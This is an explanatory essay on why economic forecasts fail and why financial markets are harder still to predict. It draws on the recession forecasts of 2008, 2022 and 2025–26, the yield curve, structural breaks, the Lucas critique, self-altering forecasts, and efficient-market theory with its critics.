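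These warnings were right about the mechanism, and a bank regulator could have acted on them without knowing the date. They are weaker evidence that anyone could have forecast the recession. In 2005 Roubini and Brad Setser warned of a different crisis, in which foreign central banks would stop financing America's external deficit and the dollar would fall sharply, possibly within two years. That crisis did not happen, and the dollar rose during the 2008 financial crisis. So many economists make predictions that someone will have predicted almost any disaster, so a forecaster's record has to include the warnings that proved wrong.

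### The recession that did not come

In 2022 forecasters made the opposite mistake, predicting a recession that did not come. The Federal Reserve was raising interest rates quickly to bring down inflation, and most economists expected this to cause a recession. Economists surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal* in October put the chance of a recession within a year at 63 percent, up from 49 percent in July, according to investingLive (2022). They expected output to shrink slightly in each of the first two quarters of 2023. BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported a 60 percent chance from a similar survey and a 100 percent chance from a model by Bloomberg's own economists.

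The recession did not come. By November 2023 the Philadelphia Fed's panel expected growth of 2.4 percent for the year (GlobeSt, 2023), up from the 0.7 percent it had forecast a year earlier. In December 2022 the Philadelphia Fed's *Livingston Survey* (2022), a smaller panel of 16, had made a rare central forecast of a recession. It wrongly predicted that output would shrink at an annual rate of 1 percent in the second half of 2023.

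How bad a failure this was depends on the form of the prediction. A 60 percent chance of recession leaves a 40 percent chance of none, so one episode can't refute it. The Professional Forecasters' quarterly probabilities look somewhat too high. If the four quarters of 2023 had been independent, the chance that output would fall in none of them would have been about 8 percent. They aren't independent, so the true figure is higher. The absence of a recession did refute the forecast from the model that gave a 100 percent chance. That model used 13 economic and financial indicators, and its previous estimate had been 65 percent. There have been far too few American recessions for any statistical model to justify certainty.

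Some forecasters disagreed with the majority. A team at Claremont McKenna College (2022) declined to call a recession although GDP fell in the first two quarters of 2022, because employment was still growing strongly. In July 2023 Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, cut his estimate of the risk of recession to 20 percent after a low inflation figure, as Xie (2023) reported in *A key predictor of economic trouble is flashing red*, whose title refers to the yield curve.

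### The yield curve

The yield curve compares interest rates on government debt of different lengths. Long-term debt usually pays more than short-term debt, and the curve "inverts" when it pays less. Phillips (2026), in *Why the Treasury yield curve is important*, gives one theory of why an inversion might precede a recession. Banks borrow at short-term rates and lend at long-term rates, so an inversion removes their profit on new loans and they lend less. Another theory is that investors who expect a slump also expect the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates, which lowers long-term rates today.

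Between 1969 and 2020, the rate on ten-year debt fell below the rate on three-month debt eight times, and a recession followed each time. The Cleveland Fed's *Yield Curve and Predicted GDP Growth* also lists false signals in 1966 and in 1998, when the yield curve was only very flat. The curve inverted in 2019, but bond traders could not have known a pandemic was coming, so its success in 2020 was partly luck. Eight cases are also a small sample, and analysts chose this measure after seeing that it had worked.

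The gap between an inverted yield curve and a recession has always varied. BMO, a Canadian bank, calculated that the seven recessions before the pandemic began between 6 and 17 months after the curve inverted. The same part of the curve inverted again in late 2022, so a recession should have started by the spring of 2024, but none came. The New York Fed's model, which uses this measure, still put the chance of a recession by June 2025 at about 56 percent, according to NBC Los Angeles, but none had started by then.

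Econbrowser's *The Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (2026) summarises Menzie Chinn and Laurent Ferrara's attempt to explain the failure. They added the debt service ratio, the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments, to the model. For American data, this raised the share of variation that the model explains from 0.26 to 0.57 and removed the false alarm of 2024. Even when they estimated the model only on data from before 2020, it predicted the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2008–09, and none in 2024.

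That is encouraging, but it isn't a true out-of-sample test, because they knew about the missing recession when they looked for a variable to explain it. In the model's favour, other researchers had proposed the debt service ratio in 2020, before the curve failed. Only the next recession, or the next inversion without one, will show whether the repaired model works.

A commentary at Econlib (2024) argues that because the Federal Reserve tries to prevent recessions, it would respond to an infallible signal by cutting interest rates, and the recession might not happen. A signal can therefore remain accurate only if policymakers don't fully trust it or can't respond in time.

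In September 2026 two measures of the yield curve moved in opposite directions. The gap between ten-year and two-year rates narrowed to about 0.2 percentage points, which worried some investors, while the gap between ten-year and three-month rates widened to about 1 point. In October the Cleveland Fed's model gave a 10.6 percent chance of a recession within a year, about what one would estimate from how common recessions are. On 3 December, EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no signals as of Dec. 3* (2026) put the gap between ten-year and two-year rates at 0.22 points. The indicator for the Sahm rule, which signals a recession when average unemployment rises more than half a point above its recent low, stood at zero.

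### The calls of 2025 and 2026

The next wave of American recession forecasts followed President Trump's announcement of large tariffs on 2 April 2025. Within two days JPMorgan raised its estimate of the risk of a recession to 60 percent, as Hetzner (2025) reported in *‘There will be blood’*. Barclays forecast that output would shrink in 2025, and Citi cut its growth forecast to 0.1 percent, according to Fortune (2025).

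On 9 April Trump paused many of the tariffs for 90 days, and Botros (2025) reported that Goldman Sachs withdrew a recession forecast moments later. The New York Sun's *Big Wall Street Bankers Drop Recession Odds* (2025) reported that after a temporary deal with China in May, JPMorgan put the risk of recession below 50 percent and Barclays dropped its recession forecast. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2025), forecasters expected growth of 1.9 percent for 2025.

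These forecasts were wrong as predictions of 2025, but they are harder to judge as conditional projections because the tariffs the banks had assumed did not stay in place. Even so, a firm that cancelled an investment in April because of the forecasts would have been worse off.

In the first half of 2026, surveys of consumers, businesses and farmers fell to levels normally seen in recessions, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *The Economy* (2026). In the spring, the Philadelphia Fed's panel of forecasters raised its estimate of the risk that output would fall later in the year, then lowered it in the summer. The economy kept growing, and no recession forecast made in 2025 or 2026 had come true by early December 2026.

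Economists now disagree mainly about the more distant future. In Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026), the most common answer for when the next recession will start was 2029 or later, and respondents thought the most likely cause was a collapse in spending on artificial intelligence. Oxford Economics, a consultancy, is more pessimistic. Pringle (2026), in *The seeds of the next recession are being sown*, reported that the firm warned of a "deep and painful" recession and thought the economy looked increasingly late in its cycle. But an expansion's age alone is poor evidence that a recession is near. Loungani and Trehan cite research on the United States since the Second World War which found that expansions do not become more likely to end as they grow older.

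## Why is an economy so hard to forecast?

Events that nobody could have known about explain only some forecasting failures. British inflation stayed above the Bank of England's forecasts long after the energy shock was public knowledge, and American forecasters overestimated interest rates for decades. Economists have proposed several other causes. Better models or more data could reduce some of them, but would do very little about others.

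### Shocks from outside the model

Every economic model takes some things as given, as the Bank of England's does with energy prices, and none has an equation for the start of a war or an epidemic. When one of these things changes, the forecast will be wrong even if every equation in the model is right.

In *Forecasting Pitfalls*, the Oxford economist David Hendry (2003) imagines someone in 1945 trying to predict how many coal miners Britain would have between 1975 and 1985. The forecaster would have had to foresee the OPEC oil cartel, the 1970s oil crisis and the discovery of oil and gas under the North Sea, and then guess whether the government would protect the coal industry anyway.

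Don (2000), in *Forecasting in macroeconomics*, estimated how much such shocks matter. The CPB, the Dutch government's forecasting office, which he directed, ran its model many times with random errors added to each ingredient. Errors about outside conditions, such as world trade, foreign prices and exchange rates, accounted for 49 percent of the variance of the forecast error for business output growth one year ahead. For consumer prices, they accounted for 60 percent one year ahead and 91 percent four years ahead.

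The office also reran its past forecasts with the true values of the outside variables, which lowered the mean squared error of its one-year GDP forecasts by 40 percent. That is equivalent to a fall of about 23 percent in the root mean square error, so a forecaster who knew next year's oil price and world trade in advance would still have made errors about three-quarters as large. Outside shocks probably explain less of the error in American forecasts, because the United States depends on trade far less than the Netherlands does.

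A larger model can forecast some outside conditions itself, such as demand in neighbouring countries. This doesn't work for wars or epidemics, and it helps little with oil prices and exchange rates, which are even harder to forecast than output.

### When the average moves

A structural break is a lasting change in the relationships or averages on which a model was estimated. Hendry and Michael Clements have argued since the 1990s that breaks are the main reason forecasts go badly wrong for long periods. *Economic Forecasting* (Hendry and Clements, 2001) contrasts this view with an older theory, which assumed that the model described the economy well and that the economy would not change much. Under those assumptions, the model that best fitted the past would also forecast best, but in practice it often doesn't. They cite a study in which the Norwegian central bank's model was less accurate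 than crude extrapolation for forecasts up to a year ahead, and more accurate only at about three years.

A simple example shows how a break causes forecast errors. Suppose growth each year equals 0.5 times the previous year's growth plus 1.25. Average growth is then 2.5 percent, because a year of 2.5 percent growth is followed by 1.25 + 1.25 = 2.5 percent. After a bad year with growth of 1 percent, the equation gives 1.75 percent and then 2.13 percent, closing half of the remaining gap to the average each year. Now suppose the average drops to 1 percent, perhaps because productivity is improving more slowly. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume growth falls to 1 percent at once and stays there.

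| | Actual growth | Old model's forecast | No-change forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 (the break) | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Year 2 | 1.0 | 1.75 | 1.0 |
| Year 3 | 1.0 | 1.75 | 1.0 |
| Year 4 | 1.0 | 1.75 | 1.0 |

Neither method predicts the break, but from the second year the no-change forecast is exactly right, while the old model is 0.75 percentage points too high every year. The old model's longer forecasts are worse. At the end of year 1 it predicts 1.75, 2.13 and 2.31 percent for the next three years, and it predicts the same recovery again each year because it always forecasts a return to the old average, which no longer applies. The long series of American interest rate forecasts that were too high shows a similar pattern, except that the average kept moving.

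Other faults in a model are less harmful. Leaving out a relevant variable makes forecasts less precise, but the errors still centre on zero because the constant already includes the variable's average effect. The same is true if the 0.5 changes to 0.3 while average growth stays at 2.5. Hendry and Clements list nine sources of forecast error, including bad data and badly estimated equations, and conclude that shifts in averages and trends do the most damage.

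Forecasters can correct for a break after it has happened. One method is to adjust the next forecast by the latest miss. In the example, the model was 0.75 too high in year 2, so the forecaster subtracts 0.75 in year 3 and gets 1.0, which is right. But suppose growth fell to 1 percent in year 1 only because of a long strike, and the average is still 2.5. The old model's forecast of 1.75 for year 2 is then the best available, and the no-change forecast is 0.75 too low. Growth in year 1 is the same in both cases, so the forecaster can't use it to tell a break from a temporary fall.

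Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, tested these methods on British growth from the start of 2008 to mid-2011. They forecast growth over the year to each quarter, one quarter ahead. Forecasts from an equation using only past growth were 1.1 percentage points too high on average, with a root mean square error of 1.6. Adding the equation's latest error to each forecast cut the average error to 0.1 and the root mean square error to 1.0. A larger model that included inflation and interest rates had a root mean square error of 2.0, which fell to 1.1 when they used the same estimated relationships to forecast changes from the latest figure. The no-change forecast was nearly unbiased, but its root mean square error was 1.6, the same as the original equation's, because growth fell and then recovered so quickly. The test was easier than real forecasting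 because it used growth figures as they stood in July 2011, not those available when each forecast would have been made.

British unemployment gave the opposite result. Output fell by 6 percent in 2008–09, but unemployment rose only from 5.5 to 8 percent. In the early 1990s, a 2 percent fall in output had raised it from 7 to 10 percent. A model that predicted unemployment from output would have been far too pessimistic. Castle and colleagues instead used the gap between the real interest rate and the growth rate, which had tracked unemployment for 150 years. This relationship held, and the forecasts for 2009–14 were good. Adding the latest forecast error to them made them worse.

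So a correction reduces errors after a break but makes forecasts less accurate in years without one. A better method can shorten the run of errors after a break, but it can seldom predict the break itself. Hendry (2005), in *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting*, concludes that breaks are the key problem, rather than limited information. More data from before a break only give a more exact estimate of an average that no longer holds.

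### The Lucas critique

Governments cause some breaks themselves. The American economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that people act on what they expect policy to be, so a relationship estimated under one policy is likely to change when the government adopts another.

His best-known target was the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that firms hire more people when inflation is higher than they expected, because they mistake a general rise in prices for stronger demand for their own goods. Suppose also that unemployment equals 5 percent minus half the gap between actual and expected inflation, and that for years people expect inflation of 2 percent. A statistician sees unemployment of 5 percent when inflation is 2 percent and 4 percent when inflation is 4 percent, and fits the equation unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation. The equation matches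 the past data perfectly and forecasts well.

A government relying on the equation might accept permanent inflation of 4 percent to bring unemployment down to 4 percent. But once people see that policy has changed, they expect inflation of 4 percent, and unemployment goes back to 5 percent. The equation accurately described the past, but the policy based on it leaves the country with higher inflation and no more jobs than before.

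Lucas praised the short-term forecasting record of the models of his day. He explained it partly by forecasters' practice of re-estimating their equations and adjusting the constants whenever errors ran in one direction. Such adjustments keep next quarter's forecast on track but provide no evidence about what would happen under a new policy. His critique is therefore more damaging to policy calculations than to short-term forecasts, which is a problem for anyone who hopes economists can give up forecasting and simply calculate the effects of policies.

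Economists responded by building models from things that a change of policy should not affect, such as how people weigh spending now against spending later. The Bank of England's COMPASS is one of these models. Such models could reduce the problem, but they rely on assumptions about how people form expectations, and the Bank's staff and Committee still had to add their own judgement about wages after 2021. Lucas's examples were thought experiments, so they do not show how large the shifts are in practice. He expected people to adapt slowly in most cases, and a small policy change of a kind governments have often made before probably changes past relationships very little.

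### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can itself change what people do. In 1928 the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this made economic forecasting impossible in principle. The historian Walter Friedman (2014), in *Fortune Tellers*, quotes his claim that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure." Morgenstern compared the forecaster to Sherlock Holmes trying to outguess Professor Moriarty, who is trying to outguess Holmes. Hendry gives the example of a mechanic who warns a driver that the brakes are about to fail. The driver has them replaced, and two days later complains that the brakes worked perfectly.

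Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon in the same year, answered that a correct public forecast can exist if the forecaster allows for how people will react to it. Suppose inflation will be 4 percent if the central bank does nothing, but the bank raises interest rates enough to lower inflation by half a point for each point of inflation in the published forecast. Inflation is then 4 − 0.5 × the forecast. A forecast of 4 percent leads to inflation of 2 percent, and a forecast of 2 percent leads to 3 percent. But a forecast of 2.67 percent leads to inflation of 4 − 1.33 = 2.67 percent, so it comes true. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

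The 2023 survey *Performative Prediction* explains why this works more generally. On a graph with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side, both within fixed limits, the forecast is correct wherever the outcome line meets the diagonal on which the two are equal. A line that runs across the whole graph without a gap must meet the diagonal somewhere, but a line with a jump may not. For example, inflation might be 4 percent if the central bank does nothing. If the bank acts only when the forecast is above 3 percent, and then forcefully enough to bring inflation down to 2, any forecast of 3 or less leads to inflation of 4, any higher forecast leads to inflation of 2, and no published number can be right. Emergency responses to a crisis often come in jumps like this.

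Even where a correct forecast exists, finding it requires knowing the whole system, including how far people will believe the forecast, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole market economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) is more encouraging about forecasts given as probabilities. It proves that a forecaster can always find calibrated predictions with a manageable amount of computing, even when the predictions influence events. Calibrated roughly means that events given a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time.

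Uncertainty about the reaction also gives an honest forecaster a reason to publish a biased number, as *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) explains. Suppose that in the inflation example the central bank is equally likely to ignore the forecast or to lower inflation by a full point for each point forecast. The average reaction is still half a point. A forecast of 2.67 leads to inflation of either 4 or 1.33, a miss of 1.33 either way, so the mean squared error is 1.78. A forecast of 2.4 leads to inflation of 4 or 1.6, and the mean squared error is 1.6. The lower forecast has a smaller error, even though inflation will average 2.8, because it reduces the size of the bank's unpredictable reaction.

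Nobody knows how much this matters. Don reports that Dutch unions and employers take his office's forecasts into account when they negotiate wages, but he could not think of a proper way to test whether the forecasts were partly making themselves true or false. Forecasters can allow for reactions they understand, such as a central bank's usual response to inflation, but better models do not help much when the reaction is unpredictable.

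### Late and revised data

Forecasters start from official figures that can be badly wrong when first published. In January 2009 American statisticians reported that output had shrunk at an annual rate of 3.8 percent in the last quarter of 2008. They later revised the fall to more than 8 percent. Anyone who used the first figure to forecast 2009 thought the economy was much healthier than it was.

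Castle and colleagues note that a wrong starting figure has the same effect on a forecast as a structural break. The right response is the opposite, though. If growth really has dropped from 2.5 to 1.0, the forecaster should lower the next forecast, but if the 1.0 is a mistake that statisticians will later revise to 2.5, the forecaster should ignore it. Mistaking one for the other makes the forecast worse, and telling them apart can take several more quarters of data.

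Errors in early data are one of the smaller causes in ordinary times. In Don's simulations, they caused 3 percent of the variance of the error in forecasts of business output a year ahead, and 14 percent for the government's budget balance. But these are averages, and good early figures would have been most valuable in episodes such as the end of 2008. Governments can also reduce this cause more easily than the others, by using tax records, card payments and frequent business surveys, which can reveal a downturn weeks before the first GDP figures.

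### Too few crises to learn from

The United States has had about a dozen recessions since the Second World War, and very few of them came with a banking crisis. That is too little evidence to test a theory of what causes recessions, and it makes false patterns easy to find. An indicator that has a 50% chance of signaling before any given recession, purely by luck, has a 1 in 256 chance of signaling before eight in a row. A researcher who tried 1,000 such indicators would expect to find about four that had signaled before all eight. Counting false alarms would rule out many of these, but the researcher can also adjust the threshold or the lead time until the record looks better.

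Hendry describes three ways to handle past shocks in a model. Modellers can treat each shock as a one-off and remove its effect, but this doesn't help them forecast the next one. They can add a variable that explains the shock, as British economists did with financial deregulation after the boom of the late 1980s, but they usually learn which variable they needed only afterwards. Or they can treat booms and slumps as states that recur, which might give some warning but needs many examples of each.

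Researchers can get more examples by studying many countries at once, but this helps only so much because countries differ and their recessions often have a common cause, as in 2008–09. More data will accumulate only as fast as new crises happen, and the economy will change in the meantime.

### Predicting patterns, and risks without odds

Friedrich Hayek thought economists were wrong to expect exact forecasts. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, he argued that prices and wages depend on particular circumstances known only to millions of separate people. Statisticians can collect totals and averages, but not all the facts that determine them. He gave the example of a ball game between players of about equal skill. Someone who knew each player's attention, perceptions and physical condition at every moment could probably predict the score, but nobody can find out all those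 facts.

Hayek thought economists could still predict patterns. For example, they can predict that a rent ceiling well below market rents will lead to a shortage of homes to let, but not how many homes will be lacking or in which streets. Hayek regarded such predictions as scientific because they can turn out false. But he did not offer a precise test of when numerical forecasts stop being useful. The Bank of England's record suggests that this depends largely on how far ahead the forecast is for, since the Bank's forecasts lose their advantage over a simple equation by two years ahead.

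In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight drew a related distinction between "risk", where people can work out the odds, as a fire insurer can from thousands of past fires, and "uncertainty", where they have no basis for doing so. In 1937 John Maynard Keynes gave the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead as examples of uncertainty, writing, "We simply do not know." He considered the weather only moderately uncertain.

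Published margins of error cover risk much better than uncertainty. The Bank's fan chart leaves out the pandemic, so it shows what to expect if nothing similar happens again. Don also objects that a calculated margin of error assumes the model is right, which nobody can fully test.

Forecasters on sites such as Metaculus regularly estimate the probability of events that have never happened before, and their scores over many questions show that some are much better at this than others. But most of these questions are settled within months, so they provide little evidence that anyone can give reliable odds on a war or a financial crisis ten years away.

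### Why weather forecasts have improved

In January 2017 Andy Haldane, then chief economist of the Bank of England, called his profession's failure to foresee the 2008 crisis its "Michael Fish moment". Fish was the BBC weather forecaster who told viewers not to worry about a hurricane hours before a violent storm hit southern England in October 1987. Dimitri Zenghelis, who used to run the British Treasury's economic model, thought economists deserved some of the criticism because they oversell what their forecasts can do.

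Weather forecasts have become much better since then. Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet wrote in 2015 that forecasts three to ten days ahead had gained about a day of range per decade, so a six-day forecast was as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. Economic forecasts have no comparable record of progress. Hendry and Clements cite a 1986 assessment by Terence Burns, a long-serving chief economic adviser to the Treasury, who saw little improvement in the accuracy of its forecasts over time despite much better models.

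The atmosphere is also a complex system. Small errors in measuring it today grow until a detailed forecast is of little use after about two weeks. Satellites and faster computers have improved weather forecasts by reducing those starting errors and letting models represent the air in finer detail. These methods work because the physics stays the same, so data from the storms of 1987 are still useful for building models. Meteorologists also get far more practice. A weather centre that issues a global forecast twice a day can check more than 700 a year, while the Bank of England publishes four.

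Above all, an economic forecast, unlike a weather forecast, may well affect what it predicts. John Mason, a former head of the Met Office, Britain's weather service, made this point in a 1986 discussion of Hendry's work.

| Cause | Does weather forecasting share it? | Could better models or more data reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside shocks | Rarely, as with a volcanic eruption | Partly, for foreign demand; hardly at all for wars and epidemics |
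| Structural breaks | Very little, because the physics is fixed | They can shorten the errors afterwards but seldom foresee the break |
| Changed behaviour under a new policy | No | Partly, if the model describes people's aims and expectations well |
| Forecasts that alter the outcome | No | Yes if the reaction is predictable, otherwise very little |
| Late and revised data | Yes, but readings arrive within hours | Yes, considerably |
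| Too few crises | Partly, for extreme storms | Slowly, as new cases occur |
| Scattered knowledge and unknown odds | It shares the complexity, but few events of a wholly new kind | Very little |

Economists can improve most at measuring present conditions and forecasting the next few months, where their work is most like meteorologists'. Don doubted in 2000 that forecast errors could fall significantly, because external surprises and unexplained shocks would continue to cause most of them. The Bank of England's errors since 2021 in forecasts two and three years ahead are consistent with his view.

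## Why should financial markets be even harder to predict?

Economists' forecasts are most accurate for the next few months, partly because an economy has momentum. A country with high unemployment this month will almost certainly have high unemployment next month, and traders can't change that. In a financial market, traders who spot a pattern try to profit from it, and their trading removes the pattern.

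Suppose a share trades at 100, and everyone learns that it will be worth 110 next month. Anyone who buys it at 100 will make 10 percent in a month, so traders rush to buy, and its owners refuse to sell for much less than 110. If investors require a return of 1 percent a month, the price climbs today to 110 ÷ 1.01, or about 108.9. After that, only news can move the price by much more than 1 percent over the month, and news is by definition what nobody knew beforehand. If someone could forecast the news, traders would act on the forecast, and the price would already include it.

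The argument also works when nobody is sure what the share will be worth. Traders then push today's price to the point where

expected price next month = today's price × (1 + required return)

where next month's price includes any dividend. The expected price change is therefore just the required return on today's price.

It can still be possible to guess which way a price will move. Suppose a drug company's shares will be worth 100 if the regulator approves its only drug and 50 if not, and the chance of approval is 80 percent. If we ignore the small return that investors require, the price today is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90. Anyone who predicts a rise will be right four times out of five. But the likely gain is 10 and the unlikely loss is 40, so the average profit is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0. An adviser can therefore predict the direction of prices correctly most of the time without knowing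 anything that other traders don't.

Paul Samuelson gave the formal proof in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (1965). In his model, past price changes don't help to predict the next one. Eugene Fama developed the idea into the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect available information, so traders can't use it to earn abnormal returns. His *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970) distinguished three versions, where the information is past prices, everything public, or private knowledge as well. Fama called the full hypothesis extreme and did not expect it to be literally true. He credited the French mathematician Louis Bachelier with stating and testing a version in 1900, which researchers then ignored for sixty years.

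The hypothesis applies only to prices that people can trade, so other quantities in the same market may be quite predictable. The VIX index, for example, measures how much traders expect American share prices to swing over the coming month. Nobody can buy the index itself, and its movements are partly predictable. But traders can buy futures, contracts whose payoff depends on the index's future level. Aragon, Mehra and Wahal found in *Do Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly?* that futures prices already reflected the predictable movements and were themselves unpredictable.

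### When the required return changes

Prices can be predictable even if nobody is making a mistake, because the return investors require can vary. In a recession, people worry about their jobs and want a bigger reward for owning something that might lose value. If investors expect a share to be worth 110 in a year, they will pay about 105.8 for it when they require 4 percent and only 100 when they require 10 percent. An economist who sees the low price in the recession can predict a higher return. The extra 6 percentage points are payment for taking a risk that other investors wanted to avoid.

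Lucas (1978), in *Asset Prices in an Exchange Economy*, showed that prices in a competitive market need not be martingales, which are series whose expected next value is the current one. In his model, identical consumers own shares in the economy's sources of output. Output varies randomly, and share prices vary with it. Sims (1980) reached the same conclusion about prices in *Martingale-Like Behavior of Prices*.

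Varying returns make the efficient market hypothesis hard to test. Suppose that the shares of small firms have returned 12 percent a year for decades, and a researcher's model of risk implies that investors should require only 8. Investors may have been undervaluing small firms, or small firms may carry a risk that the model leaves out, and the researcher can't tell which from the returns alone. Economists call this the joint hypothesis problem, because every test of efficiency is also a test of some model of required returns. Fama accepted such a model as "the unavoidable price one must pay" for a testable theory. John Campbell's survey *Empirical Asset Pricing* calls the joint hypothesis as much an opportunity as a problem.

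The problem also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since a defender can attribute almost any pattern to an unmeasured risk. But this defence is much weaker over short periods. A required return of 8 percent a year is only about 0.03 percent per trading day, so if a trading rule reliably earned 1 percent a day, that return could not be a reward for ordinary risk. Over five or ten years, differences in required returns add up, and it becomes much harder to tell a pricing mistake from a reward for risk.

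### Someone has to pay for the research

If prices already contained everything worth knowing, nobody would pay for research, and then it is hard to see how the information would get into prices. Grossman and Stiglitz modeled this problem in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). Traders choose between a safe asset and a risky one, and they can pay a fixed cost to learn something about the risky asset's return. Informed traders buy when their information is favorable, which raises the price. The others try to infer from the price what the informed traders know, but they can do this only roughly, because random changes in the supply of the asset also move the price.

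Traders go on buying information until it is no longer worth the cost. At that point

(uncertainty for the uninformed) ÷ (uncertainty for the informed) = e^(2ac)

where uncertainty is the variance of the asset's return given what each group knows, *a* measures how much traders dislike risk and *c* is the cost of the information. If *a* × *c* is 0.05, the uninformed face about 11 percent more variance than the informed. As the cost falls towards zero, the gap closes and the price reveals nearly everything.

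If the supply of an asset doesn't vary, its price reveals everything the informed traders know. Each of them could then stop paying for information and do just as well. But if they all stop, the price contains no information, and someone can profit by buying information again. The market can't settle in either state, so prices have to stay inefficient enough for traders to recover the cost of their research. Grossman and Stiglitz wanted to redefine the idea of efficient markets rather than reject it.

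Their result allows some people to predict prices better than others, but only if they have paid for better information, and the marginal trader's gains just cover the cost. An economist who reads the same published statistics as everyone else has no such advantage.

### Do prices move too much?

Robert Shiller, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics with Fama and Lars Peter Hansen, doubted that news could explain most price movements. In a 1981 paper he treated the price of a share as a forecast of its true value, meaning the dividends it will eventually pay, discounted to the present. The true value equals the forecast plus an error. If the forecast is a good one, the error is unrelated to it, so

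variance of true value = variance of price + variance of the error

and the price can't vary more than the value it forecasts. A weather forecaster in a town where temperatures run from 10 to 20 degrees has no reason to issue forecasts that run from 0 to 30. Shiller compared a century of American share prices with the dividends later paid, and found that prices were 5 to 13 times too volatile.

The joint hypothesis problem applies here too, because Shiller's main test assumed a constant required return. Small changes in that return have large effects on prices. A share that will pay a dividend of 4 next year, with dividends growing by 2 percent a year for ever, is worth 4 ÷ (0.06 − 0.02) = 100 if investors require 6 percent, and 80 if they require 7. Critics also objected that firms keep dividends smooth, so dividends look steadier than the business prospects behind them. These objections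 weaken the claim that investors were irrational, but prices still move far more than dividends alone can explain. Economists disagree about how much of the extra movement comes from changing attitudes to risk and how much from investors' moods. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences mentioned both when it awarded the prize, along with "market frictions", according to Financial Advisor's *Fama, Shiller, Hansen Win 2013 Nobel Prize in Economics* (2013).

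### Why a wrong price can last

If investors' moods push a price too high, better-informed traders should sell until it is right again. Economists call this kind of trading arbitrage, and it is often risky. Suppose a share is worth 100 and trades at 120. A fund can sell it short, which means borrowing the share and selling it, hoping to buy it back later for less. But if the price goes to 150 first, the fund has lost 30 per share. If it had only 25 of capital behind each share, it goes bankrupt even though it was right about the value, and it has to buy the shares back, which pushes the price even higher. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1997 that professional arbitrageurs are especially exposed because their clients withdraw money after losses. They may therefore have the least money to trade with when prices are most wrong. The Bedre Foundation's repost of the 2013 prize announcement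 also gives borrowing limits as a reason why smart investors can't always correct a price.

In March 2000 the American technology firm 3Com sold a small part of Palm, its handheld computer business, on the stock market. It planned to give the rest to its own shareholders, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed its first day at about $95, so a 3Com share should have been worth at least $143, even if the rest of 3Com was worth nothing. It closed at about $82. Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler explained the gap by noting that Palm shares were very hard to borrow, so few people could sell them short. Different required returns can't explain it, because investors could get the same Palm shares more cheaply by buying 3Com.

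But an economist can know that a price is wrong without knowing where it will be next year. Suppose a share is overpriced by 20 percent and its true value grows by 6 percent a year. If the market corrects the error within a year, the price falls by about 12 percent. If the correction takes five years, the price rises by about 2 percent a year. An economist who is right about the overpricing could therefore still get the direction of next year's price wrong. So even if Shiller is right, share prices are still very difficult to forecast a year ahead.

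### "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?"

In *Voodoo Economics* (1991), the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey applies the efficient market argument to forecasters. Her example is an agricultural economist who predicts next month's corn price on the radio. If he knew better than the traders at the Chicago Board of Trade, he could make $500 by buying or selling corn for future delivery. By borrowing against his house, he could make $500,000, and eventually $500 million. McCloskey concludes that because he isn't rich, he doesn't know better than the traders.

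The economist might answer that he has no capital. McCloskey replies that he could find partners. She describes a group of well-known economists at Stanford and Chicago who tried this in the early 1970s. They were sure that interest rates of 6 to 7.5 percent had to fall, and complained that their bankers would not lend them money to bet on it. Rates rose, and the economists lost heavily. She quotes Samuelson, who thought that neither a dentist nor an econometrics professor could expect to beat people who count the cocoa pods in Africa. Grossman and Stiglitz would add that the pod counters spent money to get their advantage.

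Wealth is a crude test of knowledge, though, because some people don't care much about money and others get rich by luck. The question works better as a warning to customers about anyone who sells a price forecast that would be worth more if they kept it and traded on it. McCloskey's *The Art of Forecasting* (1992) gives the example of Otto Eckstein, whose forecasting firm, Data Resources, had revenues of $84 million in 1984. The firm did not speculate on its own forecasts of prices and interest rates.

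McCloskey accepts that the argument "applies only to profitable forecasts", and that forecasts of quantities are not normally profitable. But some would be, because share prices usually fall around recessions, and anyone who could date the next recession before other investors could make a fortune. She uses the same argument against "fine-tuning", the attempt to prevent every downturn with small, well-timed changes in taxes and interest rates, since an economist who could foresee downturns that clearly would already be rich.

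This is a good argument against claims to know more than the market, but it doesn't show that a forecast is inaccurate. If everyone correctly expects inflation of 2 percent next year, prices already allow for it and nobody can profit from the forecast, but a finance minister can still use it to plan a budget. *Persuading our Peers*, a post on the economics blog The Money Illusion, argues that Irving Fisher's failure to predict the 1929 crash is irrelevant to his ability as an economist, because theory implies that such predictions are almost impossible. That is too generous to Fisher, who confidently recommended shares in 1928. His advice on shares fails McCloskey's test, but his work on other questions doesn't depend on that advice.

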